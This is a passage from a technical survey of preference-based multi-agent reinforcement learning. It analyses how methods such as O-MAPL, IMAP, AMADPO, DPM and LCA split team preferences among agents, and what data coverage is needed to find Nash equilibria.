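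The implementation is also less constrained than the theory. Another network computes the weights and the constant b from all the observations and, for Q, the joint action. In principle, b could then represent the team's entire value function, and the agents' own terms would contribute nothing.

### O-MAPL's results

The SMAC experiments cover 19 maps, with 2,000 labeled pairs for each. In one version, a rule labeled the pairs by preferring the trajectory from the better dataset, for example "medium" over "poor". In the other, the language model GPT-4o compared descriptions of the trajectories. Averaging the published win rates over the 19 maps gives:

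| Method | Rule-based labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the preferred trajectories | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Each agent learns from the team label alone | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Learned reward, then a multi-agent algorithm | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Plain sum of local values | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% |

Training each agent separately attributed the team's label entirely to that agent's behavior, and it performed worse than plain imitation. Adding up the agents' values raised the average by nine or ten points. The learned weights that distinguish O-MAPL from the plain sum added about three more. With rule-based labels, the plain sum was slightly better than O-MAPL on two maps and equal on a third. Standard deviations were around 20 points on most maps, so the ranking of these two methods on any one map means little.

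O-MAPL did better on most maps with GPT-4o's labels than with rule-based labels. *O-MAPL* presents this as a sign of the promise of language models. Imitation gained even more, about four points, which suggests that GPT-4o picked better trajectories to copy. We can therefore learn little from the gain about how credit is divided among the agents.

MAMuJoCo has only rule-based labels, for 1,000 pairs per task, because the researchers could not extract from the robot's state the information a language model would need. O-MAPL's average return on the Hopper task was 1,114, against 847 for the plain sum. It led by about 2% on the other two tasks, with 1,406 against 1,376 on Ant and 4,382 against 4,288 on HalfCheetah, but both of these gaps are smaller than the standard deviations.

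### A separate signal for each agent

Bui and the same colleagues then adapted the approach to agents that keep collecting new data. In their method, IMAP, the environment gives only one number, at the end of each episode. After every batch of episodes, the program compares episodes and prefers the one with the higher number. They argue that learning from these comparisons is more robust than training a reward model to reproduce the raw numbers. In another version, a small language model, Qwen-4B, compares summaries of the episodes that include the final result and details such as the units' health.

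IMAP learns the local functions qᵢ and vᵢ much as O-MAPL does, but then uses them to calculate a reward for each agent:

rᵢ = qᵢ − γ E[vᵢ(next local state)].

With fixed weights, the team's learned reward is R = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ + (1 − γ)b. The policies do not imitate recordings. They train by PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps and limits how far each step can go. PPO needs an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected, known as the advantage. A central critic V estimates the team's future return from each state, and the error of its estimate at step t is

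δₜ = Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

The team's advantage Aₜ is δₜ plus the later errors, each multiplied by γλ once for every step after t. The parameter λ is between 0 and 1, and a larger λ gives later errors more weight.

The usual multi-agent version of PPO trains every agent on Aₜ. If the team does well at some moment, every agent's latest action becomes more likely, including the action of one that did nothing useful. IMAP uses the team's advantage only to train the critic. Each agent's policy trains on a local advantage, built in the same way from the local errors

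δᵢ,ₜ = rᵢ,ₜ + (γ/wᵢ) (V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)).

So an agent's signal contains its own reward but also the change in the team's prospects.

Bui and colleagues state a theorem for joint policies in which the agents act independently:

∇J(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇Jᵢ(πᵢ).

Here J is the team's objective, Jᵢ is the objective agent i pursues with its local advantage, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policies raises an objective fastest. If the theorem holds, agents that each follow their own signal also move the team in a direction that improves its return.

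One can verify this directly for λ = 0. Given the state, the teammates choose their actions independently of agent i, so their immediate rewards in the team's advantage average out of agent i's gradient. V(sₜ) also drops out because it is fixed before the action. This leaves wᵢrᵢ + γV(sₜ₊₁), and multiplying the local advantage by wᵢ leaves the same two terms.

For larger λ the argument fails, because agent i's current action can affect its teammates' later rewards. Bui and colleagues cover the general case by claiming that the team's advantage equals the weighted sum of the local ones plus a constant. As printed, this identity fails for two or more agents. Each local error contains the full change in the team's value, so with n agents the weighted sum counts it n times. Replacing that change with (γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))/(n wᵢ) in each local error would fix the identity, but each agent's gradient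 would still omit the effect of its action on teammates' later rewards. The theorem is therefore best read as holding for a one-step look-ahead.

The look-ahead affects how credit is assigned. The faulty split described earlier gave agent 1 an extra 5 for each step in the left-hand room and took 5 from agent 2. If both agents can see which room they are in, IMAP's two losses cannot rule out this split, since they contain only the team's totals. The split does no harm when λ = 0, because the bonus is the same for all of agent 1's actions in the current state. With a larger λ (typical settings are close to 1), the bonus from later steps enters agent 1's advantage and rewards the actions that led the team into the room.

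### Do the local signals help?

Bui and colleagues tested IMAP on nine SMACv2 maps, with five training runs each. On the six maps with Protoss or Terran units (two of the game's three factions), IMAP's published win rates average 34.2% with rule-based comparisons and 38.5% with comparisons made by Qwen-4B. Ordinary multi-agent PPO, which received only the final result, averaged 9.2% and won no games on four of the six maps. A version that first estimated a reward for each step from the final results, then ran PPO on it, averaged 24.2%. On MAMuJoCo, where they used only rule-based comparisons, IMAP's return on HalfCheetah was 3,854, compared with 2,479 for the version with estimated rewards and 1,824 for ordinary PPO.

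These comparisons test the whole method. To isolate the local advantages, Bui and colleagues also trained a variant in which every agent used the team's advantage. On the maps with ten units a side, the win rates were:

| | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated step rewards, then PPO | 21.4% | 28.2% | 21.0% |
| IMAP, team advantage for every agent | 31.7% | 36.2% | 26.2% |
| IMAP, local advantages | 33.6% | 38.2% | 27.8% |

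The local advantages add less than two points in these figures, with standard deviations of 1.5 to 3.7 across the five runs, although Bui and colleagues call them crucial. Replacing estimated rewards with IMAP's learned values, while giving every agent the same advantage, adds between five and ten points. Most of IMAP's success on these maps therefore seems to come from a better team reward. In a second ablation, which compared three small language models as evaluators, the more capable models led to higher win rates.

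### Teams with good and bad members

Kou and colleagues note that an agent can perform better in the recording the evaluator rejects. A method that makes every agent imitate the preferred recording then trains that agent to copy its worse behavior. They call the result a preference-behavior mismatch, since the agents do not behave as the evaluator wanted. They also blame the two-phase procedure, in which errors in the reward model can carry over into the policies.

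One example comes from a SMAC map with five units per team. In the preferred recording, medium-quality policies control three of the units and poor policies control the other two. In the rejected recording, poor policies control those three units and medium-quality policies control the other two. Two units therefore perform better in the rejected recording, but they cannot be identified from the team label.

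Their method, AMADPO, deals with this by asking for more labels. For each pair, the evaluator gives the usual team comparison and also an agent-specific comparison for every agent. A preference model trains on both kinds at once and gives each agent i in a recording a score ρᵢ. The program converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

ωᵢ = exp(ρᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ρⱼ/T),

where a low T makes the weights more unequal. The policies then train directly on comparisons, with no learned reward. For each agent, the program measures a distance dᵢ(σ) between its policy and its recorded actions in the segment σ. The distance is small if the policy makes those actions more likely than the recorded behavior did. The team's distance is D(σ) = Σᵢ ωᵢ dᵢ(σ), and the loss for a preferred segment σ⁺ and a rejected segment σ⁻ is

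−log [ exp(−D(σ⁺)) / (exp(−D(σ⁺)) + κ exp(−D(σ⁻))) ],

with a constant κ between 0 and 1 that adjusts the influence of the rejected segment. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with closeness to the policy in place of reward. It pulls the policies toward the preferred segment and pushes them away from the rejected one.

In the rejected segment, the program reverses the weights by using −ρᵢ. Suppose three agents have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and T = 1. In a preferred segment their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the policies mainly copy the best agent. In a rejected segment the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the policies mainly move away from the worst. The loss only pushes policies away from the actions in a rejected segment, and it pushes less hard against the agents who did well there. Kou and colleagues describe this as learning from good agents in both segments, which is not strictly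 true of the rejected one.

For the experiments, Kou and colleagues trained teams with standard algorithms, saved policies during training and sorted them into poor, medium and good. They then assembled teams from policies of different quality on 12 SMAC maps. A script assigned team labels based on the true rewards and agent labels based on the quality of the policy controlling each unit. Each of the 24 datasets had 500 labeled pairs and another 3,000 that the preference model labeled.

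AMADPO had the highest average return of all the preference-based methods on 17 of the 24 datasets. Its average across all 24 was 9.6, compared with 7.1 and 6.1 for multi-agent versions of two single-agent methods that also train policies directly on comparisons but have no agent weights. AMADPO also beat ICQ with the true team reward on 19 datasets. This is less surprising given that the agent labels show which units had the better policies, information the team reward does not contain.

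It is hard to tell how much the reversed weights contribute. On one map's lower-quality data, the return was 9.46 with the reversal and 6.82 without it, and the published ablation shows lower scores without the reversal on all four datasets. But the four average scores reported without the reversal also appear, with two of them swapped, in another ablation that tests a different distance measure.

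### What settles the split in each method

In MAPT, team comparisons constrain only the final sum, so how it is divided among the agents depends on the network's design, its starting values and its training. The simpler networks still did poorly with the agent labels that Kou and colleagues added, so such labels evidently help only if the model can use them.

O-MAPL and IMAP rely on the restriction that each agent's term depends on its own action. This restriction can determine the split only if the team's value is close to a sum over agents and the data include teams that mix good and bad agents. O-MAPL's rule-based labels are poorly suited to this because the preferred trajectory always comes from a better dataset than the rejected one, so good behavior by one agent tends to coincide with good behavior by the rest. IMAP collects its own episodes, which may include more varied combinations,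 but its agents improve together, so a later batch can again contain teams whose members are all about equally good. In both methods, the penalty on the team's step rewards does not affect the split.

AMADPO divides the team's preference using additional data, in the form of agent labels. These labels identify the unit with the better policy, which is not necessarily the unit that did more for the team in that episode. A skilled unit may have had nothing to do, or may have died early to an unlucky attack.

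High win rates don't show that a method assigns credit correctly, because a team can succeed with the wrong credits. In the work-and-rest game, an equal split teaches agent 2 to work for no reason, and the team still earns the full reward of 3. The mistake would show up only if working carried a penalty or if agent 2 could be more useful elsewhere. A more direct test would include a unit whose actions have no effect and check whether the method learns to give all of those actions the same credit.

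## Does it help to ask about each agent separately, or to let a language model do the comparing?

Asking about individual agents can show how to split credit when team comparisons cannot. In the game where only agent 1's work matters, suppose again that the recordings show only teams in which both agents work or both rest. If resting earns no credit, team comparisons show that w₁ + w₂ = 3, but not how to divide the 3. Suppose the evaluator also watches a working team and says which agent contributed more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the evaluator names agent 1 with probability σ(w₁ − w₂). If that happens about 95% of the time, then w₁ − w₂ = 3, so w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.

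The same reasoning works for any number of agents. Let Rᵢ(τ) be agent i's total reward in the trajectory τ, and R(τ) the team's. Then

Rᵢ(τ) = [ R(τ) + Σⱼ (Rᵢ(τ) − Rⱼ(τ)) ] / n.

With enough labels, team comparisons determine R(τ) up to a constant, and between-agent comparisons determine the differences Rᵢ(τ) − Rⱼ(τ). Together they determine each agent's total, up to one constant that all the agents share. This holds even if an agent's reward depends on what its teammates do. The two kinds of comparison therefore rule out the faulty split in which agent 1 earned 4 for resting and agent 2 lost 4. Under that split, the evaluator would name agent 1 more than 99.9% of the time for a team at rest, but an evaluator who knows that neither agent contributed would name each half the time.

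The extra information comes from the evaluator, because nothing in these recordings shows that agent 2's work is useless. An evaluator who judged by effort would call the two equally hard-working agents a tie, which would support credits of 1.5 each. So between-agent comparisons leave part of the credit assignment to the evaluator, who has to understand the task well enough to do it.

The evaluator must also be equally consistent when comparing agents and when comparing teams. Suppose that comparing agents is harder, so the evaluator names agent 1 only 82% of the time. The labels then imply that w₁ − w₂ = 1.5, and the credits are 2.25 and 0.75. Agent 2 did nothing useful but gets a quarter of the credit, even though the evaluator usually named the right agent.

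### Comparing agents at every step

Kang and colleagues add between-agent comparisons to trajectory comparisons in DPM, and they use a language model to collect the labels. In general, a reward model can learn from both kinds of label by minimizing a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = − Σ log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)) − λ Σ log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The first sum covers pairs of trajectories. The second covers pairs of agents in the same trajectory, where the evaluator judged that agent i contributed more than agent j. The weight λ matters most when no reward function can fit both kinds of label.

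According to Kou and colleagues, DPM has GPT-4o rank the agents' actions at every time step of a recording. These rankings show which agent did better at each step, but not which steps mattered. For example, adding the same amount to every agent's reward at step 12 leaves the ranking at that step unchanged, so credit across time still has to come from the trajectory comparisons.

Kang and colleagues report significant improvements over their baselines in SMAC and conclude that DPM optimizes individual rewards effectively. As with the other methods, better results alone don't establish this. Kou and colleagues did not test AMADPO against DPM, so their experiments don't show whether ranking the agents at every step works better than comparing each agent with itself. They object to DPM mainly because it needs a detailed description of every environment in words and a very large number of rankings,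 which are expensive whether a person or a language model provides them.

### When the agents have different jobs

Comparisons between agents are most doubtful when the agents have different roles. An evaluator could compare a striker with a goalkeeper by estimating how much worse the team would have done without each player's actions. But the evaluator would have to imagine two hypothetical matches and decide what each player would have done instead. In the game where both agents must work, removing either agent's work hurts the team equally, so by this measure neither agent contributed more.

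Comparing two agents in the same clip may reveal little about the less prominent one, even when the comparison is correct. Suppose the striker's credit is 5, and the goalkeeper's is 1 for standing in the right place and 0 for standing in the wrong one. The evaluator prefers the striker 98.2% of the time when the goalkeeper is in the right place and 99.3% of the time when the goalkeeper is in the wrong one. The goalkeeper's reward depends on this difference, which would take hundreds of labels to detect. If the evaluator instead compares the goalkeeper's play in two clips, one with good positioning and one with bad, the better clip wins 73% of the time, which is easy to distinguish from chance.

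Mu and colleagues avoid comparisons across roles by giving each agent its own teacher. A teacher who only compares goalkeeping with goalkeeping never has to weigh saves against goals. In episodes of fixed length, it also doesn't matter if the striker's teacher is more generous than the goalkeeper's. However, labels for individual agents don't show how much each agent's improvement helps the team. A teacher who sees the role too narrowly could prefer a goalkeeper who never leaves the goal, even when the team needs one who does. AMADPO's preference model also trains on team comparisons and gives the agent-specific ones a weight between 0 and 1.

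### Five boats defending an island

If all the agents have the same job, comparing them can be as simple as checking which ones followed a rule. In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) simulated five uncrewed boats (USVs) defending an island from five faster attackers that head straight for it. The evaluator watches an episode and marks each defender as good or poor.

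They sort this feedback into three types. Intra-agent feedback concerns one boat's conduct, such as whether it stays inside a permitted area. Inter-agent feedback concerns how the boats behave toward one another, for example whether their paths cross dangerously. The third type, which the paper variously calls intra-team and inter-team feedback, concerns the group's tactics, such as whether each defender takes on a different attacker. The types help evaluators organize what they see, but they do not affect the learning. In all three cases, the program pairs every good boat with every poor boat from the same episode and minimizes

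loss = − Σ log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), summed over good boats i and poor boats j.

If three of five boats are marked good and two poor, those five marks give six pairs, each matching a good boat with a poor one. If all five get the same mark, there are no pairs, so an episode in which every boat broke the rule gives the reward model nothing to train on.

These labels also determine only the differences between the agents' rewards, not the sum, which is the reverse of team comparisons. Kim and colleagues let each boat's reward depend on what all the boats did. Their reward model could therefore add 5 to every boat's reward in episodes with a long chase without changing the loss, which would give the boats a reason to prolong the chase. Fine-tuning keeps the original reward, which is given for stopping attackers, and adds λ times the learned rewards at the end of the episode, so the damage is limited only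 while λ is small.

ChatGPT wrote a script that applied one rule of each type to the episode logs, and this script, not a person, labeled the boats. The paper's "LLM evaluator" is thus a fixed rule that a language model wrote. For each rule, the researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 episodes and then fine-tuned a policy that had already learned the task.

| Rule | Reward model's accuracy, team labels | Reward model's accuracy, agent labels | Rule satisfied before → after fine-tuning | Island defended before → after |
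|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7% → 72.4% | 85.3% → 84.7% |
| Don't cross paths | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6% → 45.0% | 85.3% → 89.5% |
| One defender per attacker | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6% → 59.9% | 85.3% → 88.7% |

Labels for individual boats made no difference for the simplest rule but helped considerably with the two rules that involve several boats. This is good evidence that agent labels make it easier to learn which boats broke a rule. The result does not show that the labels lead to better policies, because Kim and colleagues left team labels out of the fine-tuning stage.

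The gains from fine-tuning are modest, between about five and eight percentage points, and were measured by the same script that supplied the labels. The boats also became better at defending the island under two of the rules. Kim and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between those rules and the task, since the learned rewards for both correlate weakly but positively with the original reward (0.31 and 0.20, against −0.22 for the circle rule). However, fine-tuning also gave the boats 10% more training, and the paper reports no policy that received the extra training without the feedback.

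The results depended heavily on λ, the weight of the learned reward. With λ at 5 or less, the boats obeyed the rule more often and defended the island about as well as before. With λ at 25 or more, they no longer defended it at all. Raising λ too far could also reduce obedience, which rose at first and then fell under the rule of one defender per attacker.

### Judging a neighborhood instead of a team

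In a large network, such as a city's traffic lights, no evaluator can watch everything. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore shows each agent's evaluators short recordings, H steps long, of only that agent and the agents within κ links of it. If four agents form a chain and κ = 1, agent 1's evaluators see agents 1 and 2, and agent 2's evaluators see agents 1, 2 and 3. The evaluators compare two recordings of the neighborhood as they would for a small team, and the probability that they prefer one depends on the difference in the neighborhood's total reward.

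The method has no learned reward. Instead, every agent tries out a random change to its policy and keeps it if the neighborhood seems to do better:

1. Each agent i draws a random direction vᵢ and adds μvᵢ to the parameters of its policy, where μ is a small number.
2. The agents run the old policies and the changed ones, K times each.
3. For each of the K pairs of recordings, M evaluators say which one they prefer.
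4. The agent converts the share that prefer the changed policies into log-odds, averages over the K pairs, divides by μ, and moves its parameters along vᵢ by that amount times a learning rate.

Suppose 60% of the evaluators prefer the changed policies. The log-odds are log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With μ and the learning rate both at 0.1, the agent moves its parameters by 0.41vᵢ. If 40% preferred the change, the agent would move its parameters by the same amount in the opposite direction.

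All the agents change their policies at the same time, so a neighbor's good change can make an agent's bad change look successful. Repeating the trial K times does not help, because every repetition uses the same changes. The confusion averages out only over many rounds, because the agents draw their changes independently, so a bad change coincides with a neighbor's good one about as often as with a bad one. Smaller neighborhoods leave fewer agents whose effects can be confused, but the evaluators then miss effects on agents farther away.

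Dai and colleagues prove a limit on what the restricted view can cost. The gradient for agent i differs from the correct one by at most

BR [ (H + 1)γ^H + 2γ^(κ+1) ] / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward for one agent at one step and B limits how strongly the agent's parameters affect its choices. The limit shrinks exponentially as H and κ grow, because an agent's influence takes time to travel through the network and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The guarantee is weak at the settings of their main experiment, though. With γ = 0.9, H = 20 and κ = 1, the limit is about 417BR, while the correct gradient itself can never exceed 100BR. The good results there are an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't explain.

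In that experiment, four agents had to reach a common goal on a five-by-five grid. Their average return came close to the best possible value and exceeded that of two baselines, one of which received the true rewards. The method also beat both baselines in a second task, where 20 predators chased 10 prey. Performance in this task improved as evaluators saw more of the chain, which suggests that the narrow view loses useful information. The task violates the theory's assumption that each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, because predators that catch the same prey share the reward.

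### A language model as judge of each action

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, use a language model to judge one agent's action at a time. Their method, LCA, gives the model the agent's action, the situation before and after the step, and a written description of the task that calls this agent "ego" and the others "teammates". The program labels the later situation as better for that agent if the model rates the action as helpful to the team, and labels the earlier situation as better if it doesn't. One agent can therefore get a favorable label and another an unfavorable one for the same step, whereas a single label for the team would require weighing the good action against the bad one.

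From these labels, the program fits a score Φᵢ for each situation from agent i's point of view, using the Bradley–Terry model. The agent's reward for a step is the change in its score,

rᵢ = Φᵢ(after) − Φᵢ(before),

except that an agent that stays still gets nothing. Agents with the same job share one scoring model, while agents with different jobs get separate ones, so the method does not have to compare a rescuer with a rubble-clearer.

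Lin and colleagues call the reward potential-based, but it lacks the discount factor in the shaping formula given earlier, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve equilibria when γ is below 1. The exception for staying still causes another problem. If a teammate moves and agent i's score drops from 5 to 3 while agent i stands still, agent i receives no penalty. It can then earn 2 by restoring the earlier situation, and it could in principle repeat the cycle.

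The instructions to the language model also affect the credit. In one task, two agents must each press a different switch to open a door. If each waits to see where the other is going, neither chooses a switch. Lin and colleagues therefore tell the model to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team. In the game where both agents must work, an agent would then get full credit for working even if its partner rests. This avoids penalizing a good agent for its partner's bad actions, but it can teach the agent to rely on a partner that doesn't help.

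### How often is the language model right?

The evidence on label accuracy is mostly indirect, because researchers usually judge labels by the policies they produce. Lin and colleagues compared three language models with a set of hand-written ranking rules, which they treated as an estimate of the truth. Each policy learned from 1,000 to 4,400 judged steps per scoring model, and they repeated every experiment three times.

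In the task with the switches, GPT-4o's labels led to the best possible return, as did the hand-written rules. Labels from a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters led to slower learning, and those from the version with 8 billion produced no useful policy. In a task where five pistons push a ball to the left, both Llama models did well, but GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics, and the policies trained on its labels learned a little more slowly. In a third task, where one agent clears rubble and the other treats victims, GPT-4o's labels worked slightly better than the rules, because the rules always put clearing the blocked passages first, even when a harmless piece of rubble was right next to the agent. A low agreement rate with such rules could therefore mean that the rules were wrong.

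LCA learned much faster than the usual methods trained on the team's reward, including the plain sum of Sunehag and colleagues. But the researchers compared them over LCA's short training time, and they note that the value-decomposition methods began to learn much faster after a few hundred thousand more steps. The experiments therefore show that the language model's labels save training time, but they don't show that the labels lead to a better final policy.

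LCA handles errors by asking the language model the same question several times. If a share q of the answers favors the later situation, the best-fitting score difference for that pair is log(q/(1 − q)). This is about 1.1 when three of four answers favor the later situation and 0 when two do. The agent therefore gets little or no reward when the model's answers conflict.

To test this, Lin and colleagues took labels from the hand-written rules and randomly reversed 20% or 30% of them. On the switch task, one label per step at 70% accuracy produced no useful policy, but four labels per step produced some. At 80% accuracy, four labels raised the return to the best possible value. These results are expected if errors are independent, because the chance that at least three of four labels are wrong is then about 8% at 70% accuracy and 3% at 80%. Lin and colleagues chose these accuracies for the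 test rather than measuring them from a language model.

Real errors are often not independent. A language model that is wrong about how a piston moves the ball will probably give the same wrong answer four times, and the program will treat that answer as a confident label. Repetition did help with the 70-billion-parameter model. Its policies reached the best return on the switch task with two answers per step, so at least some of its errors varied from one answer to the next.

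Kim and colleagues also tested random errors by reversing 10% of the script's labels. The reward model's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0% for crossing paths and from 94.7% to 91.0% for one defender per attacker. A mistake in the script itself would be more serious, since it would affect every similar episode in the same way. The accuracy figures could not reveal such a mistake, because they measure how well the reward model reproduces the script's labels, not whether a sailor would agree with them. Neither test covers deliberately altered labels.

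In *O-MAPL* and the later work of Bui and colleagues, language models compared only whole teams. A model can make that comparison from the final result, without identifying which agents were responsible.

### How many labels each approach needs

The cost depends on the number of agents n and the number of steps T. The table counts labels for one pair of recordings with T = 50, leaving out repeated queries to a language model:

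| What the evaluator judges | Number of labels | 5 agents | 10 agents | Evaluator in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team | 1 | 1 | 1 | Usually scripts or language models |
| The team, and each agent across the two recordings (AMADPO) | n + 1 | 6 | 11 | Script |
| Each agent as good or poor in each recording (the boats) | 2n | 10 | 20 | Script written by ChatGPT |
| Every action of each agent (LCA, if it judged every step) | 2Tn | 500 | 1,000 | Hand-written rules and language models |
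| The team, and every pair of agents at every step (DPM) | Tn(n − 1) + 1 | 1,001 | 4,501 | GPT-4o |
| Each agent's neighborhood, with 1,000 evaluators (the networked agents) | 1,000n | 5,000 | 10,000 | Simulated |

The count for DPM, which follows Kou and colleagues, grows with the square of the number of agents. But one ranking of five agents contains ten pairwise comparisons, so the language model has to produce 100 rankings for the pair instead of 1,000 separate answers. LCA needs fewer labels than the table shows because it judges a random sample of steps and reuses the scoring model for agents with the same job.

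None of these experiments tested whether people can answer the questions about individual agents quickly and consistently. Dai and colleagues point out that a trained preference model could replace the evaluators in their method, and at the scale they simulated, one would be necessary. With four agents, 500 pairs of recordings and 1,000 evaluators per pair, each update of the policies takes two million labels. That would take nearly 1,700 hours at three seconds per label, the fastest pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. At that pace, a person could label AMADPO's 500 pairs for a team of five in about two and a half hours, though following one unit through a crowded battle probably takes longer than three seconds.

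## Which comparisons are needed to find a Nash equilibrium?

Finding a Nash equilibrium from a fixed set of labelled recordings generally requires comparisons that cover the equilibrium and every way a single agent could deviate from it. Recordings of the equilibrium alone are not enough, because they do not show what an agent would gain by deviating. This holds even when each pair has a separate label for every agent, which removes the need to divide a team's preference among its members.

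*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* analyzes the case where each of n agents has its own reward, between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agents' interests may conflict. The recordings are H steps long and come from an unknown policy. Each pair of recordings has one label per agent, which follows the Bradley–Terry model applied to that agent's total reward in each recording.

The theory also assumes a linear Markov game. Every combination of a state s and a joint action a has a list of d known features, ψ(s, a), and agent i's reward is a weighted sum of them:

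rᵢ(s, a) = θᵢ · ψ(s, a).

The probabilities of the next state are weighted sums of the same features. The program receives the features but not the weights, which can differ from step to step. Any game with finitely many states and actions fits this description if each combination of state and joint action has its own feature, but then d is very large.

### Three kinds of coverage

Suppose five agents with ten actions each play a one-step game, and each agent has one fixed action in equilibrium. The paper distinguishes three conditions on the data, which in this game require the following:

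| Coverage | What the recordings must include | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | The equilibrium | 1 |
| Unilateral | The equilibrium and every change that one agent could make to it | 46 |
| Uniform | Everything | 100,000 |

Unilateral coverage needs 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 joint actions, because each of the five agents has nine alternatives. The reduction is smaller when agents randomize in equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, both players mix all three actions, so the equilibrium already involves all nine joint actions, and the three conditions coincide.

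With features, coverage is a matter of degree. The paper measures how uncertain the reward of a feature vector x remains by

u(x) = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x), where Σ = λI + the sum of (ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′))(ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′))ᵀ over all labelled pairs.

Here ψ(τ) lists the features of a whole recording step by step, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number. u(x) is small if many pairs differ in the direction x. A similar formula, without the subtraction, measures the uncertainty about transitions. A joint policy is well covered if these uncertainties are small for the states and actions it leads to.

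For a single agent, it is enough for the recordings to cover the best policy, a condition called single-policy coverage. The agent can then assume that everything unfamiliar is bad and still do about as well as that policy, without learning how bad the alternatives are. Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder because it requires checking that no agent could do better by changing only its own policy, which can't be done without information about those alternatives.

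### Two games with the same labels

The paper proves that single-policy coverage fails by constructing two one-step games. The row player chooses b₁ or b₂, the column player chooses a₁ or a₂, and the column player pays the row player the amount in the table:

| | Game 1: a₁ | Game 1: a₂ | Game 2: a₁ | Game 2: a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b₁** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **b₂** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

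In game 1, the row player does better with b₁ whatever the column player does, and the column player always loses less with a₁. The only equilibrium is therefore (a₁, b₁). In game 2, the better actions are b₂ and a₂, so the only equilibrium is (a₂, b₂).

Now suppose the recordings contain only (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), which include the equilibrium of each game. The payoffs are 0.5 in both cells of both games, so each player's label is equally likely to favor either cell, whichever game is played. No algorithm could therefore tell which game produced the labels, however many it had.

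Randomizing doesn't get around the problem. Let p be the probability that the row player chooses b₁, and q the probability that the column player chooses a₁. In a game of this kind, the Nash gap is the most the row player could get against the column player's policy, minus the least the column player could pay against the row player's. In game 1, the best responses are b₁ and a₁, so

Nash gap = (1 − q/2) − p/2 = 1 − (p + q)/2.

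In game 2, they are b₂ and a₂, so

Nash gap = (1/2 + q/2) − (1/2 − p/2) = (p + q)/2.

The two gaps add up to 1 for any p and q, so any output of the program has a Nash gap of at least 0.5 in at least one of the games.

A recording of either missing cell would distinguish these two games. In general, though, leaving out even one deviation can be fatal, as Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, had already shown for data that include the rewards themselves. In their example, the row player again receives what the column player pays:

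| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Bottom** | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is top left in game 1 and bottom right in game 2. If the recordings contain every cell except bottom left, they lack one deviation from the equilibrium in each game. The two Nash gaps then add up to at least 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more. Preference labels would be no better than rewards, because anyone who knows the rewards could generate the labels.

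Cui and Du call unilateral coverage the minimal condition, meaning that no weaker condition guarantees success in every game. Weaker coverage is still enough in some games. Suppose two agents share a reward between 0 and 1, and the recordings contain only two joint actions. If the evaluator prefers the first about 73% of the time, the rewards differ by 1, so they must be 1 and 0. The first joint action is then an equilibrium, because no deviation could give a reward above 1.

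### Why unilateral coverage is enough

The positive result in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* rests on an algorithm that looks for the policies with the smallest Nash gap, while assuming the worst about anything the data leave open. It works as follows:

1. For each agent, fit the reward weights θᵢ to that agent's labels by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set around the fitted weights, which contains the true weights with high probability.
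3. For each state and joint action, find the highest and the lowest reward that any weights in the set allow.
4. For a candidate joint policy π, work backward from the last step to calculate two numbers per agent. One is an optimistic estimate of what agent i could earn with its best response to the others, and the other is a pessimistic estimate of what it earns under π. Both include a margin for uncertainty about transitions.
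5. Subtract the second number from the first, add up the differences over all agents, and output the policy for which this estimated Nash gap is smallest.

The optimistic estimate is at least as high as the true best-response value, and the pessimistic one is at most the true value of the policy. The estimated gap is therefore never smaller than the true gap, as long as the confidence sets hold. If π̂ is the output and π\* the covered equilibrium, then

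true gap of π̂ ≤ estimated gap of π̂ ≤ estimated gap of π\*.

The second inequality holds because π̂ has the smallest estimated gap. The true gap of π\* is zero, so its estimated gap is entirely estimation error. This error concerns only the equilibrium and the episodes in which one agent deviates from it, which are exactly what unilateral coverage includes. The program's estimates can therefore be completely wrong for episodes in which two agents deviate at once.

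Suppose the recordings of game 1 include every cell except (a₂, b₂). With enough labels, the program can determine that the payoffs in the three covered cells are 0.5, 1 and 0, but the fourth could be anything from 0 to 1. At (a₁, b₁), neither player can gain by switching, so the estimated gap is 0. At (a₂, b₂), the row player might be getting 0 and could get 1 by switching, while the column player might be losing 1 and could reduce that loss to 0 by switching. The estimated gap there is 2, so the program correctly chooses (a₁, b₁).

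If the program has seen only the two diagonal cells, then as far as it can tell, each player might gain as much as 0.5 by leaving either of them, even if it knew that the payoff in both is 0.5. So the estimated gap of each cell is 1. Nobody can check unilateral coverage directly without knowing the equilibrium, but a small estimated gap shows that the output is close to an equilibrium, provided the model's assumptions hold.

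The resulting bound has the form

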